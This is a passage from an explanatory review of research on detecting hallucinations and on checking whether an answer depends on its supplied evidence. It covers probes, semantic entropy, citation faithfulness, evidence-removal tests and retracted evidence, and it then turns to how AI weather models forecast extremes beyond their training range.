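All five work well on unassociated errors. On associated errors, the last two do no better than guessing, and even the best probe isn't much use in practice. At a middle setting, it caught 60% of the associated errors but also flagged 32% of the correct answers, compared with 87% and about 8% for unassociated errors. Results for Mistral were similar.

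When the model has little information about a person, the last token's hidden state mostly reflects the wording of the question. These states therefore resemble each other, which is probably why a probe can recognise them. In a late layer of Llama, their average similarity was about 0.5, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. The average was only about 0.2 among correct answers and also among associated errors, because in both cases the hidden state contains a lot of information about one particular person.

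Cheang and colleagues also trained models to decline questions they would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, Llama declined 82% of new questions that led to such errors. It also declined 28% of the questions that led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it hadn't learned to tell these two groups apart. After training on associated errors, it declined only 33% of new questions that led to errors of that kind.

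Associated errors are concentrated on well-known people. The next table compares the people with the fewest and the most monthly views on Wikipedia.

| Llama's answers | Fewest views | Most views |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated hallucination | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated hallucination | 94% | 34% |

Even a perfect detector of unassociated errors would therefore leave 14 wrong answers for every 52 right ones about the best-known people, an error rate of 21%. For the least-known people, the error rate would be about one in six. The model makes more associated errors about famous people mainly because it recalls something about them more often, not because its recall is much less reliable.

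These signals show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, but not whether its answer is true. They are useful for catching a guess about an obscure person. They are much worse at separating correct answers from those in which the model fills a gap with something it strongly associates with the subject. These pattern completions look the most like knowledge.

### How much the labels decide

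Cheang and colleagues defined the two groups by attention to the name, so it is unsurprising that the groups differ in that attention. They acknowledge this, but answer that they also disrupted the hidden states of the name and of the last token. Each disruption affected associated errors about as much as correct answers, and unassociated errors much less. This evidence is only partly independent, because the information the model gathers at the name affects the answer largely through the attention they had already blocked.

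An error also usually needs a high probability to be labelled as associated. In the ferry example, an answer with a probability of 30% would have a divergence of only 0.17 even if blocking removed it completely. The labelling method therefore partly explains why probability can't separate these errors from correct answers.

Some associated errors may also be guesses based on the name alone. A model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston might still say that her father was another Johnston, and blocking attention to her name would change that answer. Cheang and colleagues left out questions about citizenship because the form of a name often suggests the answer, but kept the question about fathers. Guesses from names probably account for few of the associated errors, because a model could guess just as easily about obscure people, and Llama made hardly any associated errors about such people.

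*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) avoids these problems because the researchers controlled the false pattern themselves. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as birth city. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the attribute, and otherwise the researchers chose it at random. They trained small models on half of these people at different values of ρ. Probes and confidence measures that worked well at ρ = 0 did much worse at ρ = 0.9. Training models to say "I don't know" about people they hadn't seen in training also worked less well as ρ rose, and models with ten times as many parameters were no better.

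They then looked for the same effect in larger models. They roughly measured how strongly a question and its answer were associated by counting how often the things mentioned in them appear in the same Wikipedia articles. GPT-5 and three other models rated their confidence higher and repeated the same answer more often when the answer was more strongly associated with the question. In two of these models, whose parameters are public, most detectors were barely better than guessing on answers with the strongest associations.

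Wang and colleagues also analyse a simplified mathematical case in which 99% of the labels in one region of the data are +1 and 1% are −1, so the average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model that fits all its training data and also generalises will give new cases in this region a score close to 0.98. A detector that accepts any answer with a score above, for example, 0.9 will then accept the exceptions too. The model's confidence is reasonable, since 99% of these answers are right. But the model has no information about which new cases are the exceptions, so no probe could find it.

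### Asking the same question again

Someone without access to the parameters can ask a question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues applied to hallucinations in a 2024 paper in Nature, measures how much the answers vary in meaning. A program groups answers that mean the same thing, and the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday form three groups with a third of the answers each, so the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58. This correctly suggests a guess.

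If a model follows the twenty-minute interval and gives 7:00 for Damson all ten times, the answers form one group and the entropy is 0. It would also be 0 if the model had memorised the notice. Entropy measures how consistently a model gives the same answer, and a regular pattern can lead it to give the same wrong answer every time.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra attempts with errors that varied. The table gives AUROC scores for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions.

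| Method | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe combined with one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The low score for semantic entropy is almost inevitable, since the researchers selected errors that didn't vary. The other methods also did worse, which is more informative. Larger models in the study made fewer errors that varied, but about as many that they repeated every time.

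Repeated errors overlap with associated ones but aren't identical to them. When Cheang and colleagues asked Llama each question five times, agreement between the answers had an AUROC of 0.84 for detecting unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones.

The last row of the table is somewhat encouraging. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer and trained another probe on the second model's hidden states. This helps because models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave a wrong answer, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake only 9.6% of the time. A second model would help less with a scheme that both models had learned, because two models that have learned the twenty-minute interval will agree on 7:00.

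Rewording a question is a stronger test than repeating it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that at least one rewording corrects from confident errors that persist through every rewording. Even for the correctable errors, typically only 13% to 17% of the rewordings produced the right answer, so a majority vote would usually have confirmed the error.

### Features for known and unknown names

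Models have some internal information about the limits of their knowledge. Ferrando et al., in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used *sparse autoencoders*, which split a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found features that show whether a model recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. Changing these features could make a model refuse questions about names it knew, or invent facts about unknown names when it would otherwise have refused.

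Researchers at Anthropic traced "known answer" features in 2025 and found that hallucinations can occur when these features are active at the wrong time. This could happen when a model recognises a name but knows little about it. The model then answers even though it lacks the fact it was asked for.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, shows how much recognising a name can differ from knowing the facts. He tested four Polish models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Before a model began its answer, simple measures of its internal activity separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. They separated famous names from obscure real ones about as well, so the signal didn't come from something odd about the invented names.

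The smallest model already had this signal, but under strict marking it answered correctly every time for none of the 42 famous athletes, while the largest model did so for 19. Small models often identified an athlete correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The activity measures didn't reliably separate right from wrong answers about famous athletes. Semantic entropy separated them better, with an AUROC of up to 0.87, which means that many errors about familiar people vary between attempts.

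The models also barely used the signal. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented athletes, the models refused twice and hedged once. A developer could use the signal to make a model decline questions about unfamiliar names, but this wouldn't prevent the false title attributed to Lewandowski, whose name is familiar.

### Right answers that the model doesn't give

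Models sometimes give a wrong answer even though information about the right one is present inside them. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 factual questions each. When a model failed to choose the first token of the correct answer, the study checked whether the model's middle layers favoured that token over up to eight wrong answers of the same type, such as other cities.

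Researchers used three methods to read the models' middle layers. One, the *logit lens*, applies a model's final step early to see which words a middle layer already ranks highest. It ranked the right answer first in 23% to 42% of the failures, depending on the model. A trained probe found the right answer in 27% to 31%, compared with 10% to 15% for a control probe trained on random labels. A random choice among nine answers would be right 11% of the time. The three methods often disagreed about individual questions, and all three found the right answer in only 10% to 16% of the failures.

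Data on the case can therefore affect a model's internal activity without determining its answer. The wording of the prompt can also affect whether the model answers correctly, and for some questions one format produced the right answer while another didn't. When the researchers copied hidden states from the successful prompt into the later layers of the failing one, the model chose the right first token 56% to 89% of the time. Copying from a successful prompt about a different fact produced the right token at most 12% of the time.

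Ruscio and Thompson could also correct the first token in 83% to 92% of all failures by strengthening the model's support for the right answer just before its final step, but the complete answer was right in only 30% to 38% of all failures. Users cannot detect errors with these methods, because the researchers had to know the right answer to look for it or strengthen it. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. An earlier version processed the final hidden states incorrectly, which distorted several results.

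### Removing the misleading clue

A more practical approach is to find the part of the question that triggers the false association. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) ask a model which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. but was not associated with a group called the All-Stars. Both men fit the first clue, but the second rules out Clapton. The model chooses Clapton anyway, perhaps because it associates him more strongly with Warner Bros.

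The detector first removes each important phrase in turn to find the one that most affects the model's preference. It then leaves that phrase out and repeats the test on the remaining ones. If the original answer was wrong, the other clue should lead the model to switch to Stewart once "Warner Bros." is removed. If the answer was right, removing the decisive clue should leave the model unsure. A classifier learns to recognise these two patterns from labelled examples.

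How strongly an answer depends on one phrase is not enough to show that the answer is wrong. In questions about scientists, removing a key phrase changed the model's preference by 0.45 on average when its answer was wrong and by 0.50 when it was right. This agrees with Cheang and colleagues' finding that correct answers and associated errors depend on the subject to a similar degree. Detecting an error requires looking at how the preference changes, not just by how much.

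The next table gives AUROC scores for Llama-3.1-8B on these questions. The first column of results covers only questions for which a separate test showed that the model had learned the relevant facts.

| Method | Model knows the facts | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Removing phrases | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Standard probe | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Without further training, the detector also scored 0.93 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. This is the most promising result so far for errors caused by associations, but Tong and colleagues didn't test the detector on errors labelled with the attention test. The method also needs a second candidate answer for comparison, unless it is modified to work without one.

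It is also unclear whether the detector works for the reason they give. It scored highest, 0.95, on a set of trivia questions where they attributed only 11% of the errors to a misleading clue and 48% to something false the model had learned. Their theory predicts that removing phrases helps much less with learned falsehoods, so the detector may also be using other signals.

When a model has learned a false fact, Tong and colleagues recommend comparing its answer with outside evidence. On the full set of questions about scientists, a program that checked both candidates against the scientists' profiles had an AUROC of 0.99.

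## Testing whether a supplied document produced the answer

When a chatbot searches the web, answers and cites a page, a tester can supply an altered copy of the page and ask again.

Suppose the prompt includes the summer notice from Damson's quay, which gives 7:00, and the model answers 7:00 and cites the notice. The model may have copied the time from the notice, or it may have worked it out from the twenty-minute interval and cited the notice because the times matched.

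### Citations that support and citations that cause

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the document also helped to cause the statement. A document can support a statement it did not help to cause, or help to cause a statement it does not support.

| | The notice influenced the answer | The notice had no influence |
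|---|---|---|
| **The notice supports the answer** | The model copies 7:00 from the notice. | The model works out 7:00 from the interval, then cites the notice. |
| **The notice doesn't support the answer** | The model misreads the notice and gives the time of the second ferry. | The model works out 7:00 and cites a notice that gives only fares. |

A reader who opens the cited page can catch the errors in the bottom row but can't tell the two cases in the top row apart. Some systems write the answer first and then search for documents to cite, so their citations can't show where the answer came from. Other systems write the answer and citations together, which makes a faithful citation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

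Wallat and colleagues tested a system of this second type, Cohere's Command R+, on questions that people had typed into a search engine. They took a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", for which the model had cited a document, and added it to the end of a different document. The bare phrase supports nothing, so a model that cites the altered document for it is probably just matching words. When the phrase appeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the researchers had chosen that document at random, 57% if the model had identified it as relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

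In their summary, Wallat and colleagues describe this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations, but that figure applies only to documents with a planted phrase, not to the model's ordinary citations. They also don't report how often the model would cite the same documents on a second run with nothing planted.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) supports the suspicion about word matching. It examined a model's internal activity and found that the model's decisions to cite rely heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the document mentions the same person or thing as the answer.

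*ProvenAI* (2026) describes a case in which a model's citations didn't match the documents that influenced its output. Asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, the model correctly answered that both were American and cited the two documents marked as evidence in the test. Removing one of these documents had little effect, but removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the list of citations. This is only one question, and some of the changes may have been ordinary variation between runs.

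### The evidence-removal procedure

To separate influence from ordinary variation, a tester can follow these steps, starting a new conversation for every run:

1. **Repeat the unchanged prompt many times.** The variation between these runs is the *noise floor*.
2. **Remove one document**, and repeat this for each document in turn.
3. **Remove all the documents.** This shows what the model answers without them.
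4. **Replace the key fact with its opposite**, or with a different value if it is a number.
5. **Add an irrelevant document** as long as the one removed. This shows how far the answer moves when the prompt changes but the evidence doesn't.
6. **Compare the shifts.** A shift counts as evidence of dependence only if it is clearly larger than those in steps 1 and 5.

The same steps work for forecasts, with news reports as the documents.

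If the developer has turned off random word choice, every repeat in step 1 may be identical. The noise floor then looks like zero, even though a trivial change to the prompt might alter the answer, so step 5 becomes more important.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) describes a careful version of step 4. The tester replaces a value everywhere in the documents, including their titles, and asks the question again. If the model gives the new value, it used the documents, and if it gives the old one, it relied on memory. The tester discards the case if the answer contains both values or neither. Questions that mention the value are also unsuitable, because the model could copy it from the question.

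The replacement should be plausible. If the notice gives 3:00 in the morning as the time of the first ferry, a model may treat it as a misprint and answer from its training instead. Wallat and colleagues allow for the possibility that a model that used the original document will switch to other evidence when the document changes.

### A worked example

Suppose three models each receive the notice from Damson, along with a newspaper article that repeats the time and a list of fares. All three usually answer 7:00 and cite the notice. The table gives invented probabilities of the answer 7:00, each treated as an estimate from 100 runs.

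| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Unchanged, second batch | 87% | 92% | 91% |
| Notice removed | 89% | 91% | 88% |
| All documents removed | 10% | 86% | 85% |
| 7:00 changed to 7:30 in every document | 4% | 84% | 5% |
| Irrelevant document added | 88% | 89% | 92% |

For a probability of about 90%, the standard error of the difference between two batches of 100 is √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or about 4 percentage points. Differences of up to about 8 points could easily be due to chance. None of Model B's shifts is larger than that, so there is no sign that it used the documents, and it would probably have answered 7:00 whatever the notice said.

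Model A clearly depends on the documents. Removing the notice alone doesn't reveal this, because the article gives the same time.

Replacing a fact in the documents is a more direct test of grounding than removing it. When the documents give 7:30, Model C almost always abandons 7:00. If it answers 7:30 instead, it was reading the documents all along, even though removing them all hardly changes its answer, which on its own would suggest that it ignores them. Like the clerk on the quay, it relied on the notice but would have given the same answer without it.

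### How ContextCite estimates each passage's influence

Removing passages one at a time is slow for long documents and misses facts that appear more than once. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many passages at once instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the documents into passages, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random selection, keeping each passage with a probability of one half.
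3. Calculate the probability *p* that the model would still write the same statement.
4. Repeat this, typically 32 times, and fit the formula

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …

Here *v* is 1 if a passage is present and 0 if it is missing, *w* is the passage's estimated influence, and *b* is a constant. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, whereas *p* has to stay between 0 and 1.

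In one example, 32 rounds were enough for 98 sentences, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences and the fitting procedure sets most of the weights to zero. In question answering and summarisation, the method matched or beat the alternatives, which included removing sentences one at a time and measuring the model's attention to each sentence. Attention did almost as well for one of the two models but poorly for the other.

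Redundant documents are a problem even for this method. For Model A, suppose the probability of 7:00 is 90% if the notice or the article is present and 10% if both are missing. The log odds are then 2.2 and −2.2. When the notice is present, they are always 2.2. When it is missing, they average 0, because the article is still there half the time. The notice therefore gets a weight of 2.2, and so does the article. The constant is −1.1. (This leaves out the small adjustment that pushes weights towards zero.)

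| Documents present | Actual probability of 7:00 | Log odds from the formula | Probability from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and article | 90% | 3.3 | 96% |
| Only one of them | 90% | 1.1 | 75% |
| Neither | 10% | −1.1 | 25% |

ContextCite detects the dependence that removing one document misses, and it divides the influence equally. But it wrongly predicts that removing the notice will lower the probability to 75%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this kind of failure when many passages contain the same information. They suggest leaving a few of the random removals out of the fit and checking whether the formula predicts their effects.

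The problem grows as more documents repeat the same fact. If five documents give the time, each gets a weight of only about 0.28, and there is a 36% chance that none of 32 random selections removes all five at once. A tester who knows which documents repeat a fact should remove them together.

ContextCite can also miss indirect dependence. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows from the sentence before it. The method keeps that sentence in place while it scores the age, so it may give no credit to the source of the birth year. Removing a sentence from the document can also change who "he" refers to in the next sentence.

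The method needs the probability of a given text, which not every developer provides, and 32 rounds take about 32 times as much computation as the original answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reduces the computation by training one estimator, based on the model's attention, on many examples, so that scoring a new answer doesn't require a new set of removals.

### Telling a model that evidence no longer counts

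A user may tell the model to disregard a document instead of deleting it. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested ten open models this way. In their simplest task, a model must choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. For example, A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The model chooses B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again, leaving the earlier conversation in place. B is still correct, because it has the highest score. In a second version, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

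The other tasks were tracking where people are (bAbI) and judging whether a conclusion follows from given statements (FOLIO and ProofWriter). The table shows average accuracy when the models answered directly.

| Task | Before withdrawal | After, answer should stay | After, answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 46.7% | 93.1% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% |
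| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% |

In three of the four tasks, the models did worse when the answer should have stayed the same than when it should have changed. They often dropped a conclusion when one reason for it was removed, even though another reason remained. In the candidate task, OLMo-3-7B, an extreme case, was right 98.9% of the time when the answer should have changed and 0.2% of the time when it should have stayed the same. Someone who tested only cases where the answer should change would have thought the model weighed the remaining evidence almost perfectly.

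Qwen3-32B mostly avoided the problem, keeping the right candidate 97.8% of the time. Writing a short explanation first raised the average from 46.7% to 74.5%. In their explanations, two models wrote that a candidate with 774 points had the highest score, although the candidate who had lost priority had 837. They had apparently excluded the higher-scoring candidate altogether.

To find out what the second answer depended on, Park and colleagues blocked attention from the last token of the prompt to the original evidence, to the model's first answer, or to both. The next table shows the changes, in percentage points, for nine of the models in cases where the answer should stay the same.

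| Blocked | Choosing a candidate | FOLIO | ProofWriter | bAbI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (accuracy) | 51.3% | 30.8% | 28.8% | 69.4% |
| First answer | +0.9 | 0.0 | −4.3 | −9.0 |
| Evidence | −12.3 | +0.2 | −1.9 | −7.4 |
| Both | −8.2 | −0.2 | −2.5 | −39.3 |

The results don't point to a single explanation. Of the evidence and the first answer, only the evidence mattered in the candidate task, and neither mattered in FOLIO. In bAbI, blocking both did far more damage than the sum of the effects of blocking each alone, as one would expect if the evidence and the first answer partly duplicate each other, like the notice and the article.

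A small effect doesn't show that a model ignored the evidence, because later parts of the prompt may already have absorbed the information. Park and colleagues also warn against reading the differences as purely causal, because the runs without blocking used different software and separately generated first answers.

Deleting the document and starting again is a better test than telling the model to disregard it. Telling the model to disregard it leaves both the text and the earlier answer in the conversation, so the result also depends on how well the model handles retractions. Instructions to judge from the remaining evidence helped by only 3.2 points on average across five models. Fine-tuning on the same kind of task helped by 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the task, but little of the improvement carried over to other tasks.

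### Answers that move for no good reason

A model's answer can also change when the evidence stays the same. For *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 1,050 cases from published medical reports. In each case, a model receives ten possible diagnoses and then one finding at a time. After each finding, it can wait or give a final diagnosis.

The researchers added a repeated finding, a reworded finding or an irrelevant statement, none of which contained new medical information. They counted a flip if the diagnosis changed or if the model gave a diagnosis in only one of the two runs.

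| Model | Repeated finding | Irrelevant text | Reworded finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.7% | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.3% | 13.3% | 11.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 21.6% | 18.7% | 20.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.7% | 27.0% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8% | 30.6% | 31.5% |

The rates differ much more between models than between kinds of text, which suggests that the content of the added text mattered little. The study doesn't report how often the outcome changes when the prompt stays the same, so part of each rate may be random variation between runs. Many flips may also be switches between giving a diagnosis and giving none. The two models with the highest rates often gave no diagnosis, DeepSeek in 39.3% of cases and Claude in 59.8%.

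These figures show why evidence removal needs a control. Suppose that deleting a key test result changes 35% of a model's diagnoses, and deleting an irrelevant sentence changes 30%. The test result then accounts for little of the change, but without the control, the 35% would look like strong dependence on it.

Other harmless changes had effects of a similar size or larger. Across nine models, reassigning the letters that labelled the ten diagnoses changed 9.7% to 28.8% of outcomes. Presenting the same findings in a different order changed 29.0% to 52.9%, partly because the models often gave a diagnosis before seeing all of them.

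A shift in a model's answer can be a mistake even when the content of the evidence clearly caused it. In 318 cases, the researchers inserted a finding that pointed weakly or strongly to a wrong diagnosis, while the rest of the record still identified the right one. When the models saw the strong version early in the case, their accuracy was 1.0 to 26.7 points lower than with the weak version, so they were using the finding but giving it too much weight.

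Feng and colleagues also built a system that makes answers more stable. It gives the model reference notes on how to tell similar diseases apart, has it review each proposed diagnosis in a separate step, and checks that every quoted finding appears word for word in the patient's record. The flip rate fell to between 1.1% and 3.8%, and accuracy rose by 12.0 to 51.1 points. The rise in accuracy matters because a model that ignored the record would never flip either. The quotation check proves that a finding is in the record, but the model could have chosen its diagnosis for some other reason and quoted the finding afterward.

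## Numerical forecasts beyond the range of the data

Many forecasting models learn from measurements, such as air pressure or passenger numbers, instead of text. Their developers know the highest and lowest values in the training data, so they can test extrapolation directly. They withhold every case beyond a certain value, train the model on the rest, and test its forecasts of the withheld cases.

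*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes an early test of this kind from 2019. A neural network reproduced the Lorenz equations, a simple chaotic system, almost perfectly when its training data covered all of the system's behaviour. When the researchers removed one region from the data, the network performed very poorly in that region.

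Researchers have since run similar tests on AI weather models. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. A typical AI model takes the state of the whole atmosphere, predicts the state 6 or 12 hours later, and uses that prediction as its next starting point. Physics-based models instead calculate each step from equations for the motion of air. AI models now match or beat physics-based models on most average scores, but extreme events contribute very little to a global average.

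### A weather model trained without strong hurricanes

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI model could learn about the strongest hurricanes from weaker ones. The study measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. Normal sea-level pressure is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa).

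The researchers trained the model FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every moment when the pressure was below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. This excluded nearly all storms of Category 3 to 5 on the five-step hurricane scale, and about a quarter of the data. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept all the strong storms. Two other versions each lacked strong storms from only one ocean basin.

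They trained each version five times from different random starting weights, then tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa. Each trained model forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states, giving 255 forecasts per storm for each version.

| Strong storms removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| None | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
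| None (control with random data removed) | About the same |
| All | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Those in the Western Pacific | For storms there, much better than with all removed |
| Those in the North Atlantic | For storms there, much better than with all removed |

Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 140 km/h in a day in 2023, is a clear example. When the training data included strong storms, nearly all 255 forecasts predicted that the pressure would fall below 970 hPa, though about a day late. When strong storms were left out, every forecast had the storm weakening at first and its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days.

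Across the 20 storms, the model trained without strong storms had some success on the first day. But once the real pressure reached about 988 hPa, the lowest tropical value in its training data, its forecast storms almost stopped strengthening. When the researchers started it from a storm already stronger than this, it forecast that the storm would weaken. The learned pattern outweighed the accurate data the model had been given about that storm.

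The control rules out the smaller amount of training data as the cause. The model was also trained on many examples of pressures below 988 hPa, because storms outside the tropics often reach them. But those examples didn't help, because these storms get their energy differently and have a different relationship between wind and pressure. The range of the data therefore depends on the kind of storm as well as the lowest pressure in the data.

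Sun and colleagues also checked a physical rule that real hurricanes approximately obey above the lowest layer of air:

*g* × d*Z*/d*r* = *V*²/*r* + *fV*.

Here *V* is the speed of the wind around the centre, *r* the distance from the centre, *Z* the height of a surface of constant pressure, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, and *f* a number that depends on latitude. Both the fully trained model and the one trained without strong storms broke this rule within about 200 km of the centre. The fully trained model could forecast a Category 5 storm without getting the physics right, which suggests it relied on examples of similar storms.

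None of this showed up in the usual scores. The versions trained with and without strong storms were about equally accurate for global weather, tropical weather, weak storms and the paths of strong storms.

The experiment covers one kind of extreme event. Sun and colleagues trained only one model, FourCastNet, because each training run took about a week on four powerful chips. They expect other AI weather models to have the same problem because those models learn in a similar way.

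### What transfers from similar events

Two versions of FourCastNet were trained without strong storms from just one basin. Each forecast that every tested storm in that basin would intensify, with pressure falling well below 970 hPa in many cases. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong storms from that basin did about as well as the model trained on the full dataset. FourCastNet could therefore apply what it had learned about strong storms in one basin to another.

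Training data on similar events in other regions may explain some successful forecasts of apparently unprecedented weather. In 2024, rain in Dubai reached about twice the regional maximum in the training data, yet two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast it up to eight days ahead. Messori and colleagues report that researchers attribute this success to such events. A local record is therefore a weaker test of extrapolation than an event with no close counterpart anywhere in the training data.

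According to *WIND* (2026), AI weather models that start from a warmer atmosphere than the one they were trained on also tend to drift back to that training climate as the forecast continues, unless something keeps the temperature up.

Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) reported a more encouraging result from a withheld-range test in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*. They built a model that continues a rainstorm over southeast Texas from its first hours. They withheld the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey, and generated 32 continuations for each. For a typical withheld storm, about 34% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its real duration and its real peak.

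This task is easier than the one FourCastNet failed. The researchers told the model to generate an extreme storm, whereas a forecaster must predict whether one is coming. They also withheld extreme *combinations*, so the remaining storms could still include very long or very intense ones. The model can generate plausible storms for testing flood defences, but the experiment doesn't show that it can predict when such a storm will happen.

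### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for later weather that went beyond the training data instead of removing anything from it. For every land location outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. In 2020, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Neighbouring locations often broke records in the same heatwave or storm, so the number of independent events is much smaller.

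The study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the main physics-based forecast of the European weather centre ECMWF. Over all days, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES for wind, and GraphCast and Fuxi also had smaller errors for temperature. On record-breaking days, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models for heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. The gap was largest for forecasts a few days ahead. Results for 2018 were similar.

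The AI models also forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the new record passed the old one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they had a soft upper limit near the most extreme value in their training data.

This matches what happened to FourCastNet, but there is another possible explanation. Each of the three AI models gives a single forecast meant to match the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that on a certain kind of day, the temperature is equally likely to reach 34, 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C, and nobody can know which in advance. The ideal forecast is then the average, 38 °C. If the record is 39 °C, a temperature of 40 °C breaks it by 1 degree and the forecast is 2 degrees too low. A temperature of 42 °C breaks it by 3 degrees and the forecast is 4 degrees too low. The error grows with the margin even though the forecast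 is ideal and has no upper limit.

HRES is a single simulation of what might happen, not an average, so it sometimes forecasts 40 or 42 °C. A test limited to record days gives HRES credit for these high forecasts but leaves out the days when they were too high. Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem and ran other tests, including one on cases in which HRES and GraphCast both forecast a record, and HRES still did better.

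However, they had checked the standard AI models against ERA5 but HRES against ECMWF's own estimate of the weather. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on a coarser map in *Beyond the record*, checking all the models against the same data. In two-day forecasts of heat and cold records taken from ERA5, the three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when all were checked against ERA5, but larger errors when all were checked against ECMWF's estimate. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors in both cases. The evidence that the AI models are less accurate than HRES on records is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature.

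### Forecasts that give a range of outcomes

Newer AI models produce an *ensemble*, a set of different forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes. In the example above, an ideal ensemble would give each of the five temperatures a 20% probability and so put the chance of a record at 40%. The *Brier score* grades probabilities by the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The ensemble would score 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. Someone who read the single forecast of 38 °C as "no record" would get a worse score of 0.40.

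*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat records over land in 2022. It also tests the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical correction.

| | Physics-based | Physics-based, corrected | WeatherGen (AI) | WeatherNext 2 (AI) |
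|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Improvement in Brier score, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |

The AI ensembles also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but they still missed about half the records entirely, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. Against ERA5, the result was mixed. ERA5 and ECMWF's estimate often disagree about where records occurred. ERA5 contains 622,799 record cases for that year and ECMWF's estimate contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both.

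Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles further beyond the old records. For two-day heat forecasts, the AI models' scores for the part of the forecast above the record were 18–34% better than those of the physics-based ensemble. For temperatures at least two standard deviations beyond the record, the advantage rose to 55–62%. (The standard deviation here is that of the monthly extremes from year to year.)

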